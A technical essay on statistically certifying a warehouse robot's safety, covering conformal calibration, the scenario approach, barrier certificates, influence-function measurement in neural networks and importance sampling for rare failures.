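In the robot's calibration set, 49 scores lie above the cut-off, and it makes no difference how far above it they are. If one image in 100 shows a person, the set contains about ten such images. The software could leave "person" off the list for all ten and still meet its 95% target, because the target covers objects in general. To protect people, the firm has to calibrate only on images that show people, and it needs at least 19 of those images for 95% coverage.

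Voting has a similar weakness. If only one training image shows a worker lying on the floor, only one of the 100 classifiers learns from it, and the other 99 can outvote that classifier. The method protects against a single poisoned image by limiting the influence of every image, including one that shows something no other image does.

The problem is most serious for averages of harm. Suppose 999 trials cause no damage and one causes an injury costing £1 million. The average is £1,000 per trial. Capping each trial at £10,000 lowers the average to £10. Chakraborty and colleagues analyse a truncated mean that counts any value above its cut-off as zero, so the injury would disappear from the estimate.

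They prove that, when the analyst must limit the effect of every point, this truncated mean has the best possible accuracy, up to a constant factor, for data with occasional extreme values. Suppose the analyst knows only that the root-mean-square size of the values is at most r. Their formula implies that, to keep the accuracy of an ordinary mean, one value must be able to move the estimate by roughly r/√n, which is also the scale of the ordinary mean's standard error. A tighter limit makes the estimate of the harm less accurate. Requiring stability only on average avoids this loss of accuracy, but it allows a few points to have large effects, which this view is meant to prevent.

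Too much robustness can make a conclusion depend too little on its evidence. Marusic and colleagues studied Bayesian methods that limit the influence of outliers. They found that with some priors, even replacing every data point could not move the conclusions arbitrarily far, a property they call undesirable.

### Which quantities can safely be capped

A failure rate needs no further cap on the influence of a single trial, because each trial counts as 0 or 1 and changing one trial out of n moves the observed rate by at most 1/n. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, for data with fixed bounds like these, the ordinary mean is already stable and achieves the best possible accuracy up to a constant factor.

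Demanding more stability would make some estimates badly wrong. Suppose a rule let each trial move the estimated failure rate by only half as much, 1/(2n). Changing all n trials from passes to failures would then move the estimate by at most 50 percentage points, although the true rate might have gone from 0% to 100%. At least one of the two estimates would be wrong by 25 points or more, however many trials the firm ran.

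An assessor can safely cap a measurement if the cap is well beyond the failure threshold. Suppose a sensor records that a robot took 400 metres to stop on a 20-metre track. Capping the distance at 20 metres keeps that reading from dominating a fitted line, and the trial still counts as a failure. The assessor should set the cap from the track length before seeing the results, and keep the original reading for investigation.

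Limiting the influence of individual training examples is also fairly safe, as long as the firm tests the resulting robot. If the limits make the robot worse at recognising a worker on the floor, trials that include such workers can reveal it. The test trials don't need these limits, but they must include the rare situations.

The severity of rare harms should stay uncapped, or the certificate should at least report the number and size of the extreme cases separately. If an average is unavoidable, the assessor can cap only the values that make the system look safer. Suppose a robot stops 0.4 metres from a person in 99 trials, and a faulty sensor reports a gap of 100 metres in another. The average gap is 1.4 metres, above the half-metre minimum. Capping each gap at one metre lowers the average to 0.41 metres, below the minimum. Raising very small gaps to some minimum value would also make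 the average more stable, but it could conceal a collision.

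## The view that a guarantee can be computed from the points it depends on

Control engineers often want a design to depend on very few data points, because they can then prove that it will probably work in new situations. Their method, the scenario approach, dates from the mid-2000s. An engineer collects a sample of situations, called scenarios, and finds the best design that works in all of them. Most scenarios usually make no difference to the result. The ones that do are called support samples, and they form a smallest subset that produces the same design as the full data. The engineer uses the number of support samples to calculate a limit on the risk, which is the probability that the design will fail in a new situation from the same source.

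Suppose the warehouse firm has to decide how close a person may come before its robot brakes. It records the stopping distance in 1,000 emergency stops and picks the smallest trigger distance that would have been enough every time. This is the longest recorded stopping distance, say 3.1 metres. Removing the other 999 stops would not change the trigger distance, so the longest stop is the only support sample.

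The firm can't treat these 1,000 stops as independent test data, because it chose the trigger distance to fit them. The usual remedy is to hold back some data for testing. Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), in *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, stress that the scenario approach instead uses the same data for design and certification. The count of support samples corrects for this reuse.

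### Deriving the bound by leaving one sample out

Suppose the firm has N + 1 stops, holds one out and designs with the other N. The stops must be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, as with independent trials from one population.

If the held-out stop is not a support sample of the full set, leaving it out doesn't change the design. The design from the full set copes with every stop in it, including the one held out. So a held-out stop can defeat the design only if it is a support sample of all N + 1. Each stop is equally likely to be the one held out, which gives

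expected risk ≤ (expected number of support samples among N + 1) / (N + 1)

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) derives the bound this way. For the trigger distance and 1,000 stops, the bound is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The argument needs no assumption about how stopping distances are distributed. It closely resembles the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, and *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) sets out the link.

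Now suppose the trigger distance can depend on speed. The firm draws the lowest straight line that lies on or above every recorded stop. The line has a height and a slope, and it rests on two stops, so the expected risk is at most 2/1,001. If the firm had instead designed with 500 stops and tested with the other 500, all the tests would have passed only if both of those stops fell in the design half, which has about a one in four chance of happening.

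Broderick and colleagues regarded a conclusion that rested on a few households as weak. In the Mexican microcredit trial, the other households' results nearly cancelled out, leaving an effect close to zero. Here, it is reassuring that the guarantee depends on only a few stops, because the line is high enough for all of the other 998.

### A limit with stated confidence

The expected risk is an average over all the data sets the firm might have collected, and an unlucky data set can produce a much riskier design. If the number of support samples, s, is known in advance, the upper limit ε at confidence 1 − β solves

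Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) = β, summing from i = 0 to s − 1

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples from N. This is the exact binomial limit for a test with s − 1 failures. The robot's earlier figures therefore carry over: a 1% claim at 95% confidence needs 299 samples with one support sample and 473 with two.

Often nobody knows the number until the design is finished. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a software package for the scenario approach, use a limit that depends on the observed count, k. It solves

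(β/N) Σ C(m, k) (1 − ε)^(m−k) = C(N, k) (1 − ε)^(N−k), summing from m = k to N − 1

The limit rises with the count, and it is higher than the limit for a number fixed in advance. For 1,000 samples at 95% confidence, the formulas give:

| Support samples | Bound on expected risk | Limit, number fixed in advance | Limit, number counted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.68% |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.47% | 0.88% |
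| 3 | 0.30% | 0.63% | 1.06% |
| 5 | 0.50% | 0.91% | 1.40% |
| 10 | 1.00% | 1.57% | 2.17% |

Extra confidence is fairly cheap. For two support samples counted afterwards, going from 95% to 99.999% raises the limit from 0.88% to 1.96%.

Putting an observed count of support samples into the formula for a fixed number would be a mistake. *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) gives an example that fits the robot well. Suppose the firm marks out a rectangle just large enough to contain the robot's longest stop and its widest swerve. If one trial set both records, there is one support sample, and otherwise there are two. After 20 trials in which stopping distance and swerve are independent, the expected risk is 9.3% in both cases, because one trial setting both records is a coincidence unrelated to how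 extreme the records are. Treating a count of one as if it had been fixed beforehand would give 4.8%.

Carè and colleagues extend the count to properties that were not used in the design. Suppose the firm later asks how often the robot would stop with less than half a metre to spare. It counts the support sample and every other recorded stop that came that close. If there are nine others, the count is 10, which gives a limit of 2.17% without new trials.

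### Finding the support samples

Support samples are easiest to find in convex problems. Roughly, these are problems in which any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and a search cannot get stuck on a design that is better than similar designs but not the best overall. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) notes that a convex problem with d design variables has at most d support samples. They are usually the samples that the design only just satisfies, such as the stops that lie exactly on the firm's line, so the engineer can identify them from the solution.

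A leave-one-out analysis misses duplicates. If two stops tie for the longest at 3.1 metres, removing either one leaves the design unchanged, so the analysis counts zero support samples. The correct count is one, because any subset that reproduces the design must include one of the two. Wooding and colleagues' upper limit on the risk still holds in such cases, but their lower limit requires the set of support samples to be unique.

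In non-convex problems, a sample can determine which design is chosen even if that design satisfies the sample's constraint with room to spare. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes, and a single trial, in which a person stepped out from behind a shelf, rules out the cheaper one. The firm chooses the other route and uses other trials to set the robot's speed there. The shelf trial doesn't limit that speed, but without it the firm would have chosen the cheaper route.

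Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* that, to find such samples, the engineer may have to remove them one at a time and solve the problem again each time. With 1,000 samples, that could mean solving an already hard problem 1,000 more times. The resulting set may not be the smallest possible, but counting too many samples is safe because the limit rises with the count.

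Gallo and colleagues avoid the repeated runs for one class of problems, which includes scheduling power stations to meet uncertain demand. In these problems, each requirement has a threshold that depends only on the data, and the most demanding sample sets it. The number of different samples that set thresholds is an upper bound on the count, and the engineer can find it without solving the scheduling problem. On Spanish electricity data, using this bound made the limits only slightly more cautious.

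Counting too few points understates the risk. Calafiore's second paper has an example with points on a circle. Suppose people step onto a circular track at random places, and after 1,000 sightings the firm declares the longest stretch without one to be free of people. Two sightings mark the ends of this stretch, which suggests a count of two and an expected risk of about 0.2%, but the true expected risk is about 0.75%. The two sightings don't reproduce the decision, because with only those two points the longest empty stretch would be the rest of the track. A subset that does reproduce it must leave no other gap longer than the declared stretch, which typically takes well over a hundred sightings.

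### A barrier certificate from 1,000 samples

This method is hard to apply to neural networks because they have thousands of parameters and training them is a non-convex problem. Researchers have still used the scenario approach to train networks that serve as barrier certificates.

A barrier certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state of a system, such as each combination of a robot's position and speed. The number must be zero or less in every state where the system may start, and above zero in every unsafe state. As the system moves, the number must also rise too slowly to get from a starting value to an unsafe one in the time allowed. If these conditions hold for every possible trajectory, the system is safe for that period. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that the system may still be safe if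 nobody can find such a function.

An engineer with a limited number of recorded trajectories can check the last condition only on those trajectories. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train a network to satisfy the conditions, then bound the probability that a new trajectory will break them. This bound, which holds with a stated confidence, makes the result a statistical safety certificate.

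Their training procedure finds a small set of influential trajectories as it trains the network, which avoids retraining once for every sample. It starts with an empty list. Most steps adjust the network using the trajectory on the list that breaks the conditions most. The procedure adds another trajectory only when it breaks them at least as badly and would adjust the network in a conflicting direction. Training on the final list alone would produce the same network, so the list's length can serve as the count.

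For a simulated system with four state variables, Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories to obtain a risk limit of 2.04% with confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁵. Their formula gives this limit for a list of two trajectories. An earlier method, which aims to prove safety for every trajectory, could guarantee a confidence of only about 10⁻³⁰ for the same system, even with 10¹⁹ samples. The earlier method's guarantee is stronger, however, because Rickard and colleagues' limit still allows about one new trajectory in 50 to break the conditions.

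An assessor who only needs an upper limit on the failure rate can get a lower one from the same data by testing the system directly. The system existed before the trajectories were recorded, so 1,000 safe trajectories count as an ordinary test record with no failures. At the same confidence, this gives a limit of 1.1%. On another simulated system, Rickard and colleagues obtained 4.4% from the barrier certificate after two hours of computing, and 1.1% from the direct test after six seconds. The longer computation also produces the barrier function, which may later help engineers design a controller.

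The number of samples still matters a lot. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025), which adds a margin for what might happen between recorded moments, reports a limit of 21% from 100 trajectories of a similar four-variable system.

### What it costs to discard awkward samples

A few extreme samples can make a design much more conservative. Suppose the firm's longest stop was 6 metres, on a patch of oil, and the next longest was 3 metres. Ignoring the 6-metre stop would halve the trigger distance.

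The scenario approach allows an engineer to discard a stop, provided the calculation still counts it. In the leave-one-out argument, the design can then fail on a held-out sample if that sample is a support sample or one the engineer would have discarded. In Calafiore's first paper, such a sample is "either removed or decision-shaping". With r discarded samples and at most s support samples among the rest, the expected risk is at most (r + s)/(N + 1). For the trigger distance, discarding one stop out of 1,000 raises the expected risk from 0.1% to 0.2% and the 95% limit from 0.30% to 0.47%. By contrast, deleting a failure from a test record also removes it from the calculation. The length of the discarded stop does not affect the limit, just as the size of scores above a conformal cut-off does not affect the cut-off.

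With more than one design variable, how much discarding samples weakens the guarantee also depends on how the engineer chooses them. Calafiore's second paper explains that the classical limits, which allow almost any method of choosing, include an extra factor that multiplies the probability of error by C(r + d − 1, r) for d design variables. Engineers can avoid this factor by following a fixed routine of removing all the current support samples, solving the problem again and repeating.

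For the line fitted to 1,000 stops, the 95% limit is 0.47% with nothing discarded. Discarding four stops by the fixed routine raises it to 1.05%, and choosing the four freely raises it to 1.31%. Choosing freely may still be worthwhile if it produces a much lower line. *Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a structured removal scheme for prediction sets with several adjustable thresholds because that scheme gives particularly tight guarantees.

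The risk limit can rise far above the actual risk when part of the system is unsafe. Rickard and colleagues enlarged the unsafe region of one simulated system so that some trajectories entered it. Their procedure then had to discard whole lists of influential trajectories before it could find a barrier certificate for the rest. The risk limit rose to 38.7%, which corresponds to a count of about 300 out of 1,000. The direct test gave a limit of 3.8%, and only 1.3% of trajectories in fresh simulations were unsafe.

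### When someone alters a support sample

A small count supports predictions about new samples from the same source, but it doesn't make the design resistant to bad data. If a misplaced decimal point turned the 3.1-metre stop into 31 metres, the robot would be useless because it would brake for people at the far end of the aisle. There would still be one support sample, and the limit would still be 0.30%. That limit would be true because the longer distance is safer.

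In robust statistics terms, the trigger distance has a breakdown point of 1/N, the lowest possible. If the firm ignores the r longest stops, someone would have to falsify r + 1 records to push the distance up without limit, so the breakdown point rises to (r + 1)/N. The expected risk rises to (r + 1)/(N + 1), which is almost the same. The firm can therefore protect this design against a larger share of exaggerated records only by accepting a similar share of failures. At the extreme, a robot whose trigger distance was the median stopping distance would stop too late about half the time.

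An error in the other direction changes the design less but makes it riskier. If someone recorded the 3.1-metre stop as 0.31 metres, the trigger distance would fall only to the second-longest stop, but the expected risk would double. The certificate would not reflect this change because the count would remain one.

Guarding against altered data requires a different calculation. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) redefines the risk to include altered versions of each sample within a chosen range. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, replace the ordinary count with an "adversarial complexity" to allow for changes to the inputs a system receives in use. They extend their results to design data from a different source, such as a simulator, but don't address deliberate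 falsification of the design data.

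## Whether influence can be measured in large learned systems

Broderick and colleagues want analysts to report how few data points would overturn a conclusion. Such a report is only as reliable as the influence measurements behind it. Analysts can measure the influence of trials in the robot's test record exactly and in a fraction of a second, because removing a trial only changes a count in a formula. But researchers still disagree about whether anyone can measure the influence of the examples that trained the robot at all.

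### The cost of leaving out one training example

Suppose the robot's camera software learned from 100,000 images and each training run takes an hour. A full leave-one-out analysis would need 100,001 runs, or more than eleven years of computing. Repeating runs to average out the randomness of training would take even longer. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that an example's influence can also depend on the model's design and the training algorithm.

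Each retrained robot would also need its own trials. If leaving out one image raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, the firm would need about 86,000 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

None of this weakens a certificate for a finished robot, because its 299 clean trials are evidence about that robot whatever images it learned from. The influence of individual training images matters when a claim must still hold after retraining, when someone may have tampered with the images, or when the guarantee is derived from the training data, as in the scenario approach.

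### The influence formula and its approximations

Koh and Liang adapted Hampel's influence function to neural networks in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a test case z′ as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on one example. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast that error changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the average training error, or how quickly that average's gradient changes as the parameters change.

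The formula is easiest to read from right to left. As in the dropping-data check, the gradient at z is the example's pull on the parameters. H⁻¹ converts that pull into a parameter shift, which is large in directions where the training error is nearly flat, and the gradient at z′ converts the shift into a change in test-case error. Dividing by the number of training examples gives the predicted effect of removing z. A positive score means the model would do worse without z. For a large network, analysts must approximate almost every part of this calculation.

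The analyst needs a result that changes smoothly with the parameters, but a failure count changes in jumps. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a study of how language models learn grammar. They replaced accuracy with a smooth score for how strongly a model prefers the correct sentence. For the robot, the equivalent might be how strongly the software favours the label "person". An image can strongly influence that score without changing any trial's outcome.

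The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped error surface. Developers usually stop training a network before that point. The surface may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, so H may have no usable inverse. The standard remedy, damping, adds a constant to the curvature, which makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates.

Model size is a further obstacle. Dai and colleagues' models have about 67 million parameters, which is small for a language model, yet a full Hessian would have 4.5 quadrillion entries. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three substitutes for it. GradSim ignores curvature and compares the two gradients. TrackStar estimates the curvature in blocks, from correlations among the gradients. K-FAC builds each layer's curvature from smaller matrices and is, in theory, the most faithful.

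Sindlinger and colleagues also compressed the gradients and rescaled them to equal length, so that a few extreme examples wouldn't dominate. After rescaling, the scores can rank examples but no longer predict the size of a change. A certifier needs the size, because a certificate fails only if the change moves the result past the certificate's limit.

### Early doubts about the estimates

By 2022 researchers had good reason to distrust influence estimates in deep networks. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the estimates as fragile and often wrong, even for single examples, citing studies by Basu and colleagues and by Bae and colleagues.

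Bae and colleagues also found that the estimates measure something different from the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Dai and colleagues explain that, in a neural network, the estimates approximate the "proximal Bregman response function". Roughly, this describes how a trained model would shift if one example's weight changed while a penalty kept the model close to its current parameters and predictions. Retraining from scratch has no such penalty and can produce quite a different model. An estimate can therefore be accurate for the penalized model and still fail to predict the result of retraining.

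### Recent tests by retraining

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a controlled test using small language models in the style of GPT-2, trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They chose a property of sentences, such as the use of "himself" and "herself", and trained one model on all the text and another on only the sentences without that property. They kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly, since those answers appeared to depend on the removed sentences. Then they counted how many of the ten most influential training sentences for each question had the property.

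For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten had the property. The figure was at most 51% for two other kinds of grammar and at most 30% for "himself" and "herself", where an ordinary keyword search scored 100%. For facts, such as which city is a country's capital, it was at most 35%. K-FAC gave the most consistent results, and GradSim gave the worst.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may well help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But some high scores seem to come from the method. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 22% of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to their rescaling of the gradients. They used only one random seed, so the study can't show how much the rankings would change between runs.

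The grammar study by Dai and colleagues, from October 2026, gives stronger support because they removed the high-scoring sentences and retrained. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the training text. This reduced accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary, for all 15 patterns and from all five random starting points. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern hardly affected the others, so the high-scoring sentences were not just generally useful text.

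*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) found much less in fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how an already trained language model responds. The researchers looked for training examples that affected whether four models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the most influential 2.5% of the examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, which sometimes went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Changing the weights by other amounts did not produce a consistent pattern.

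When Luo and colleagues instead rewrote the responses in the same examples, the models' behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction. Rewriting also worked better on these examples than on random ones, so the influence scores had identified something useful. The choice of sensitivity measure matters here because a breakdown point counts replacements, while a dropping-data check counts removals, and a model that changes little when some examples are removed may still change a lot when they are falsified.

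The grammar and fine-tuning studies removed similar shares of their data but differed in almost everything else, including the models, the stage of training and the behaviour they measured. Neither shows why removal worked in one case and not the other. Because both removed large groups of examples, their results can't support a statement such as "no single training image changes the robot's failure rate by more than 0.1 percentage points".

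### How data points hide one another

Even in a simple regression, adding up the effects of single points can give a badly wrong estimate of a group's effect. Suppose the firm wants to know whether heavier loads increase its robot's stopping distance. In ten trials with an extra 10 kg, the robot stops 1 cm sooner than usual. In two trials with an extra 100 kg, it stops 10 cm later. A line fitted through zero rises by 0.90 cm for every 10 kg, so extra load seems to increase the stopping distance.

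Removing one of the heavy trials lowers the slope only to 0.82, because the other keeps the line in place. The estimated slope with both removed is 0.73 if we add their separate effects and 0.81 if we use the influence scores, but the actual slope is −1.00. Statisticians call this masking, because each heavy trial hides the importance of the other.

Hu and colleagues show how the error depends on leverage, a measure of how far a point's inputs allow it to control the fitted line. In linear regression, the influence score understates the effect of removing one point by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is its leverage. Each heavy trial has a leverage of 0.48, so its true effect is nearly twice what its score predicts. For c identical points, removing them all has

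c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For the two heavy trials this is 22.

The fast dropping-data check can therefore choose the wrong points as well as underestimate their effect. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt, Broderick and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures in realistic data. In one simulation, 1,000 points followed a downward trend and a single point lay a million units away on both axes. That point made the fitted line slope upwards. Because the line passed almost exactly through it, its error was close to zero, which made its influence score close to zero too, and the check picked an ordinary point instead.

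In another simulation, ten distant points reversed the slope of 1,000 others. The fast check failed again, and so did a version that used exact leave-one-out effects, because it still added up the effects of removing each point alone. Refitting the model without the chosen points didn't help either method, since refitting can only test the set the search found.

Both additive methods also failed on real data. In a study of mouse brain cells, removing 172 of 65,539 data points was enough to reverse the relationship between two genes. The methods missed this even though they could remove up to 656 points. In a sample of 340 house sales, they missed that removing three houses with swimming pools reversed the estimated effect of pool size on price.

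A greedy search, which removes the most influential point, refits the model, recalculates every point's effect and repeats, did better than the fast check. The version that used exact effects passed every test Huang and colleagues ran. With 75,000 points and 50 variables, it took 76 seconds, while the fast check took 0.03 seconds. They also recommend plotting the data, because a simple plot would have revealed the decisive points that the fast check missed.

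A fully greedy search would require retraining a neural network after every removal. Hu and colleagues tried an approximate version on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, averaging over five trained models because separate runs gave different results. Recalculating the influence scores as examples were removed still found sets with greater influence than ranking all the examples once.

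### Finding the most influential set exactly

A greedy search keeps every point it picks, starting with the one that has the largest effect on its own. If that point does not belong to the most influential set of three, the search will never find the set.

Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve this problem for a single regression slope. Each point has a weight w, its input multiplied by its error, and a cost c, its input squared. Removing a set S lowers the slope by exactly

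(sum of w in S) / (sum of c outside S)

For the two heavy trials, this is 19.0/10, or 1.90, which takes the slope from 0.90 to −1.00.

The search starts with a guess, η, for the largest change that removing k points can cause. It gives every point the score w + ηc, selects the k highest, calculates the actual change from removing them, and uses that as the next guess. When the selected set stops changing, it is provably the most influential set of that size. In speed tests, the method usually needed three rounds and never more than six, and it took less than 0.2 seconds to select 100,000 points from a million.

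Konrad and Kuschnig applied the exact method to the seven microcredit trials. Removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect in two of them, and removing 15 or fewer was enough in all seven. Broderick and colleagues' approximate search had needed 16 in the Mongolia trial. For that trial, the exact method also showed that, in one direction, an early selection in the greedy search prevented it from finding the best set at many larger sizes.

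The method works only when the effect of removing points takes the form of this ratio. A regression with other variables has to adjust for them first, and the calculation keeps those adjustments fixed while it removes points. Most nonlinear models, including neural networks, would need an approximation.

### Proving that no small set exists

The number of points that a search finds is only an upper bound on the number needed. *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) identifies published studies that treated the number from a fast search as the minimum. One study, on the imprisonment of Black people in the American South, reported that reversing its result would require removing at least 19% of the data, but Freund and Hopkins reversed it by removing less than 6%. Another, on whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, reported a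 minimum of 5%, but Freund and Hopkins needed to remove only about 3%.

Earlier methods could rarely prove the minimum number of points that must be removed to reverse the sign of an estimate when a regression had more than two or three variables. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) presents a method that can do so with hundreds of variables. It separates the direct effects of removing points from the effects of their interactions, and calculates a ceiling on the change that removing any set of a given size could cause. If that ceiling is too low to reverse the sign, no set of that size can reverse it. The proof holds for any data set, regardless of where the data came from.

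| Regression | Data points | Smallest set found that reverses the sign | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorships and reported growth | 3,895 | 110 | 29 |
| Progresa: neighbours, first period | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
| Progresa: neighbours, last period | 4,191 | 26 | 20 |
| Progresa: poor households, last period | 10,368 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon Medicaid: total healthy days | 21,881 | 72 | 21 |

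The two bounds match only for the neighbours in the first period, so the true minimum there is exactly five. For the Oregon result it is between 21 and 72. Even the wider ranges are useful, because a reader can rule out the possibility that ten bad records produced the Oregon result. Rubinstein and Hopkins needed less than ten minutes of computing for each regression. If the warehouse firm certifies a stopping distance from a fitted line, it could ask for the same kind of proof about the line's slope.

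### Why experiments alone can't certify stability

A firm that can't measure the influence of every training image might instead try to show that its learning procedure is stable in general. Kim and Barber (2022), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, call a procedure (ε, δ)-stable if

P( |fₙ(X) − fₙ₋₁(X)| > ε ) ≤ δ

where fₙ is the model trained on n examples, fₙ₋₁ is the model trained without one of them, and X is a new case. In words, leaving out one example rarely changes a new prediction by much.

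A black-box test can run the procedure on any data but can't inspect its code. To be valid, the test must limit the chance of certifying an unstable procedure to some α, such as 5%, whatever the procedure and the data.

The simplest valid test divides the data into separate batches of n examples. It trains two models on each batch, one without the last example, and counts how often their predictions for a new case differ by more than ε. With δ at 1% and α at 5%, a procedure passes if there are no large differences in 299 batches, for the same reason that the robot needs 299 clean trials. But each batch is a whole training set, so if the firm trains on 100,000 images, the test would need nearly 30 million.

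A cleverer test might reuse the same images in different combinations. Kim and Barber proved that this can't get around the need for data when the data can take infinitely many values. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extended the result to data with finitely many values and to tests with limited computing power. They prove that

chance of certifying a stable procedure ≤ α × [(1 − δ*) / (1 − δ)]^(B/n)

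where δ* is the true probability of a large change and B is the total number of examples used across all the training runs. Even for a perfectly stable procedure, with δ* equal to zero, the limit is 5.5% if the firm can afford 10 full training runs and 13.7% if it can afford 100. It gets close to 100% only at about 298 runs.

More computing power doesn't make up for too little data. Luo and Barber prove a similar limit in which the number of available examples replaces B. If the firm has 100,000 images and trains on all of them, a valid test would certify a perfectly stable procedure only about 5% of the time, which is only slightly better than issuing certificates at random 5% of the time.

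A test can show that a training procedure is stable only if it can try nearly every possible value of the data. Otherwise the procedure might behave steadily on everything the test tries but erratically when an untried image appears in the training set. Trying nearly every image is infeasible, because the number of possible colour images of even 32 by 32 pixels has more than 7,000 digits.

These limits are so strict partly because they cover every possible procedure, including one written to deceive the tester. A reviewer who can justify some assumptions about the procedure may learn more. But repeated retraining can't certify stability without such assumptions or far more data than the firm trains on.

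### What a reviewer can still establish

For an ordinary regression, a reviewer can show that a particular set of data points matters by refitting the model without them, as in the final step of the dropping-data check.

Dai and colleagues' experiment is a good template for testing a neural network. The reviewer retrains without the named set, using the same starting parameters and order of examples as before, and compares the result with removing a random set of the same size. If the two sets were equally important, the named set would appear more important in all five of five repetitions only once in 32 times. The five repetitions take ten extra training runs instead of 100,000. To show that the set would overturn a certificate, however, the reviewer also has to repeat the certification trials on the retrained systems.

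A reviewer who can read the code may also be able to prove that a procedure is stable by design. Suppose the robot's software labels an object by a vote among the five most similar of 10,000 stored images. Leaving out one stored image can change the label only if it was among those five. Each image is equally likely to be one of them, so the probability of a changed label is at most 5 in 10,000, or 0.05%, whatever the images look like. Luo and Barber also mention ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and methods that average many models trained on random parts of the data. Averaging can stabilise almost any procedure, but each model learns from fewer examples and may be less accurate.

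## Failures that are missing from the data

Leave-one-out analysis and the dropping-data check both work by removing recorded data points. Even if analysts measure the influence of every point exactly, they learn nothing about a kind of failure that never came up in testing.

An ordinary test record allows for unseen failures. When the warehouse robot passes 299 trials drawn at random from its real working conditions, the 1% limit covers every cause of failure, including those nobody has thought of, because each had its natural chance of appearing. But a limit of one failure in a million requires about three million runs without a failure, which may be too many even for a simulator. Testers therefore use shortcuts that need fewer runs but give up some of this protection.

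### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester simulates dangerous situations more often than they occur and then reweights the results. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), targeted searches found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary random simulation found none.

Each run's weight is the real probability of its situation divided by its probability in the simulation. If people running across wet floors make up one real situation in 10,000 but one simulated situation in ten, each such run has a weight of 0.001. The estimated failure rate is

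(sum of the weights of the failed runs) / (number of runs)

This estimate is correct on average as long as the simulation can produce every situation in which the robot might fail. But simulating some situations more often means simulating others less often, and the less frequently simulated ones have weights above 1.

Suppose the firm simulates 10,000 runs. The robot fails in 20 runs on wet floors, each with a weight of 0.001. It also fails once in an ordinary dry aisle, where it doesn't recognise a person carrying a mirror. The simulation produces that situation a fifth as often as it occurs in reality, so the run has a weight of 5.

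| | With the mirror failure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated failure rate | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard error | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard error as a share of the estimate | 100% | 22% |
| Largest change from removing one run | falls by a factor of 250 | falls by 5% |

A leave-one-out analysis of the full record would pick out the mirror run. If the simulator had never produced that run, the same analysis would find nothing wrong. The 95% interval would be roughly 1.1 to 2.9 failures per million, and the firm could certify a limit of one in 100,000.

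If the mirror failure really occurs five times in 10,000 situations, the simulation produces it once in 10,000 runs on average, so about 37% of 10,000-run tests would miss it. An ordinary simulation of the same length would miss it less than 1% of the time.

Adding one failure of weight 5 to the clean-looking record would raise the estimate by 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. The influence function can predict that change but not the chance that such a failure exists.

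The tester can reduce the risk by drawing half the runs from ordinary working conditions. No weight can then exceed 2, and the chance of missing the mirror failure falls from 37% to 5%. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees that hold for a finite number of runs, and such guarantees usually need a ceiling on the weights. The ceiling has to come from how the tester draws the runs, because capping the weights afterwards would hide the mirror failure, just as capping costs hid the rare injury.

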